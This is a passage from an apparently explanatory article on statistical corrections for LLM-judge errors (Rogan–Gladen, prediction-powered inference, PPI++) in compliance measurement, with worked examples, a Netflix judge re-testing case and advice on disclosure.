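To make the best use of a fixed number of labels, developers can label about ten violations and ten compliant responses as a pilot, estimate the scorer's error rates, and then aim for

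m_c / m_v = (1/f − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

In the example, this ratio is 5.75, so 1,000 labels should cover about 850 compliant responses and 150 violations. An even split would widen the margin from 2.0 to 2.6 points. The formula is an approximation for scorers that make few errors. The exact optimum here is about 13 to 1, but using it would hardly narrow the interval.

Developers don't know which responses are violations until people have labelled them. If they look for violations mainly among flagged responses, they will overestimate sensitivity unless they weight the sample.

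The corrected rate can also be less precise than the human labels alone. If people label a random 1,000 of the new policy's responses and find 40 violations, the labels alone give a rate of 4 percent with a margin of 1.2 points. According to the paper, if a scorer's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, or the corrected rate will be less precise than the labels alone whatever the violation rate, even with unlimited scored responses. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

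### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the labels and scores without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Developers have people label a random sample of the policy's responses, measure how much the scorer overcounts violations in that sample, and subtract this from the flagged rate on the remaining responses:

true rate = flagged rate on unlabelled responses − (flagged rate − human violation rate) on labelled responses.

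Suppose the scorer flags 80 of 1,000 labelled responses and people find 40 violations. The scorer has overcounted by 4 percentage points, so subtracting 4 points from a flagged rate of 8 percent on the other responses gives 4 percent. If the scorer's sensitivity had fallen to 0.40, people would find about 86 violations in the sample, and the same calculation would give 8.6 percent.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the scorer only to adjust them:

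true rate = human violation rate + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled responses − flagged rate on labelled responses).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. Developers choose the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, and this λ is close to 0 for a poor scorer.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same source. Their formulas give these margins for the running example, with sensitivity at 0.80, 1,000 random labels for each policy and 10,000 other scored responses:

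| Method | Before fine-tuning (20% violations) | After fine-tuning (4% violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 points | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.4 | ±2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 | ±1.5 |
| PPI++ | ±1.7 | ±1.0 |

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval alone. For PPI++ in the table, the effective sample size is about 2,050 before fine-tuning and 1,360 after. Adding the 10,000 scores therefore narrows the interval as much as adding about 1,050 human labels would for the policy before fine-tuning, but only 360 for the policy after.

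The benefit of using the scorer depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests that a scorer is worth using when this value is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. In the example, the value falls from 0.56 to 0.29 as violations become rarer. The paper's software accepts as few as 15 human labels, but that is far too few for a rare violation. At a violation rate of 4 percent, 15 random responses would contain no violations more than half the time.

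The main weakness of prediction-powered inference is that it can't safely reuse labels from a policy with a different violation rate. Before fine-tuning, the scorer's misses and false alarms cancelled out, so its average overcount was zero. Applying that zero correction to the new policy would leave the 8 percent unchanged, and PPI++ with the old labels would give about 12 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction would correctly give 4 percent, provided sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

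After fine-tuning on the scorer's output, however, developers have good reason to expect the scorer's error rates to have changed. They then need new labels whichever correction they use, and if they label a random sample of the new policy's responses, PPI++ is the better choice. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the labelled set contains more violations than a random sample would, or when tests have shown that the scorer's error rates are stable from one policy to another.

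### When a correction misleads

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of scorer quality called Youden's J. A one-point error in the flagged rate therefore becomes an error of 1/J points in the corrected rate. That is 1.3 points when J is 0.75, 2.9 when it is 0.35 and 10 when it is 0.10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ handles a low J better, because it gives a poor scorer little weight.

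Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one. Developers can save labels by estimating sensitivity and specificity once and using them to correct both models' rates, but the result is biased if the scorer judges one model's responses better than the other's. Fiedler simulated two models whose true rates differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, correcting with shared labels gave a worse estimate of the difference than not correcting at all.

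Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
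| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With separate labels, the Rogan–Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified Gemma as the better model but overestimated its lead, and the PPI++ interval did not contain the true difference.

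These problems would have been harder to anticipate in maths, where J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Shared labels still made a near-tie look like a clear lead for Qwen. Fiedler therefore treats J, and the difference in J between models, only as warning signs, because neither can establish that a comparison is sound.

Comparing a policy before and after fine-tuning is also a comparison between two models, so developers should label a separate sample of responses from each version, preferably to the same prompts. They should again resample whole prompts to calculate the interval.

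The correction is still needed when the agreement score on the test set is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that significance tests on raw scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was rated "almost perfect". With enough scored responses, even a slight bias towards one model's style can look like a significant difference.

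### Re-testing a scorer at Netflix

A scorer in regular use needs re-testing even if the policy stays the same, because users' questions change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix did this in experiments with its members. Netflix also described this on its technology blog on 14 October 2026.

Netflix used a language model to write short explanations of its recommendations, for example that a film is a heartfelt holiday romance like another one the member has watched. The system produced hundreds of thousands a week. Three prompted judges each checked one essential criterion. If an explanation failed, the judge's reason went back to the writing model, which had up to three more attempts. Netflix dropped any explanation that still failed.

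Each week, people re-rated about 300 explanations. The sample included ones that had passed immediately, passed after revision or failed, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict served as the correct label. Netflix then scored the judge and each rater against that label, and required

judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

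If three raters catch 90, 85 and 80 percent of bad explanations, the average is 85 and the standard deviation is 5, so the judge must catch at least 75 percent, two standard deviations below the average. The allowance grows when raters disagree more, which avoids penalising the judge in a week when the explanations are hard to judge. But it also grows if one rater is careless. With raters at 95, 85 and 75 percent, the judge would need to catch only 65 percent. A fixed minimum would prevent the threshold from falling too far.

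Netflix applied the rule to the shares of bad explanations that the judge caught, good ones that it passed, and bad ones that it rejected for the same reason as the raters. The reasons matter because the writing model uses them to revise its text. Another model compared the judge's reasons with the raters', and people agreed with its verdicts on 98.6 percent of 300 pairs. This is strong evidence that the model can match reasons, although Kong and colleagues point out that matching is easier than judging explanations. The matching model and the judge also come from the same family, so they may share errors.

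If the judge falls below the limit, Netflix's system revises the rubric using the newly labelled examples. A person must approve the new rubric before Netflix uses it, and the company keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post, the reviewer reads the changes before approving them.

The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week test, so the automatic revision never ran in live use. The weekly reviews were still useful because people noticed faults the criteria didn't cover. For example, the system compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. FORSMILE reports that some explanations met a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". When a fault kept recurring, Netflix's experts changed the guidelines for both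 the raters and the judge.

The judge passed more than 75 percent of explanations within three retries, but this is not a compliance rate. Kong and colleagues report improvements in the judge's accuracy but not its sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct the figure for the judge's errors. Netflix could estimate the true rate from its weekly labels, but would have to weight them because the sample over-represents newer titles.

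*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If developers check the estimate after every batch and stop labelling once it looks good, the true rate will fall outside a 95 percent interval more than 5 percent of the time. They should set the number of labels for each check beforehand or use a method designed for continuous monitoring.

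### What to disclose

An outsider can learn very little from a bare claim of 95 percent compliance. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the difference between 95 and 98 percent may not be meaningful, and that two developers' figures may not be comparable even when both developers nominally test the same behaviour. Fiedler recommends stating whether a rate is corrected and by what method, where the human labels came from, what the confidence interval covers, and how accurate the scorer is.

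For the financial-advice policy, assuming that sensitivity did fall to about 0.40, a useful disclosure might read:

> In a random sample of June conversations about money, 91.4 percent of responses complied with version 3 of the financial-advice rule (95 percent confidence interval 89.8 to 93.0). This PPI++ estimate combines human labels on 1,000 responses with the scorer's verdicts on 10,000 others. The scorer (version 2, threshold 0.5) flagged 8.0 percent of each group. Among the labelled responses, it flagged 34 of 86 violations and 46 of 914 compliant responses. Three people labelled each response, with an average kappa of 0.70 between pairs of labellers. The developers had trained the policy on this scorer's output. Before training, a separate sample of the same size gave a compliance rate of 80.0 percent (78.3 to 81.7). The share of acceptable questions that the policy refused to answer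 rose from 2 percent before training to 3 percent after.

A reader can use these counts to recalculate the estimate and see that the scorer now misses about 60 percent of violations, so a later figure based on this scorer alone would deserve little trust. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it would be too narrow if the raters misread the rule in the same way. Publishing the rule, the raters' guidelines and some disputed examples would help readers judge that risk.

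Developers could still publish figures only for the rules that their models follow well. Chan proposes that they report a result for every behaviour in their published guidelines or explain why they haven't tested it. They would also report results from actual use and describe serious violations. But Chan warns that pressure to show high compliance could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones. If a compliance rate rises after a rule changes, developers should therefore also publish the old wording and a result measured against it.

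Outsiders also cannot easily check the published counts. An independent evaluator with access to the policy's responses could draw its own random sample, have its own raters label it under the published rule, and compare the result with the developers' figure.
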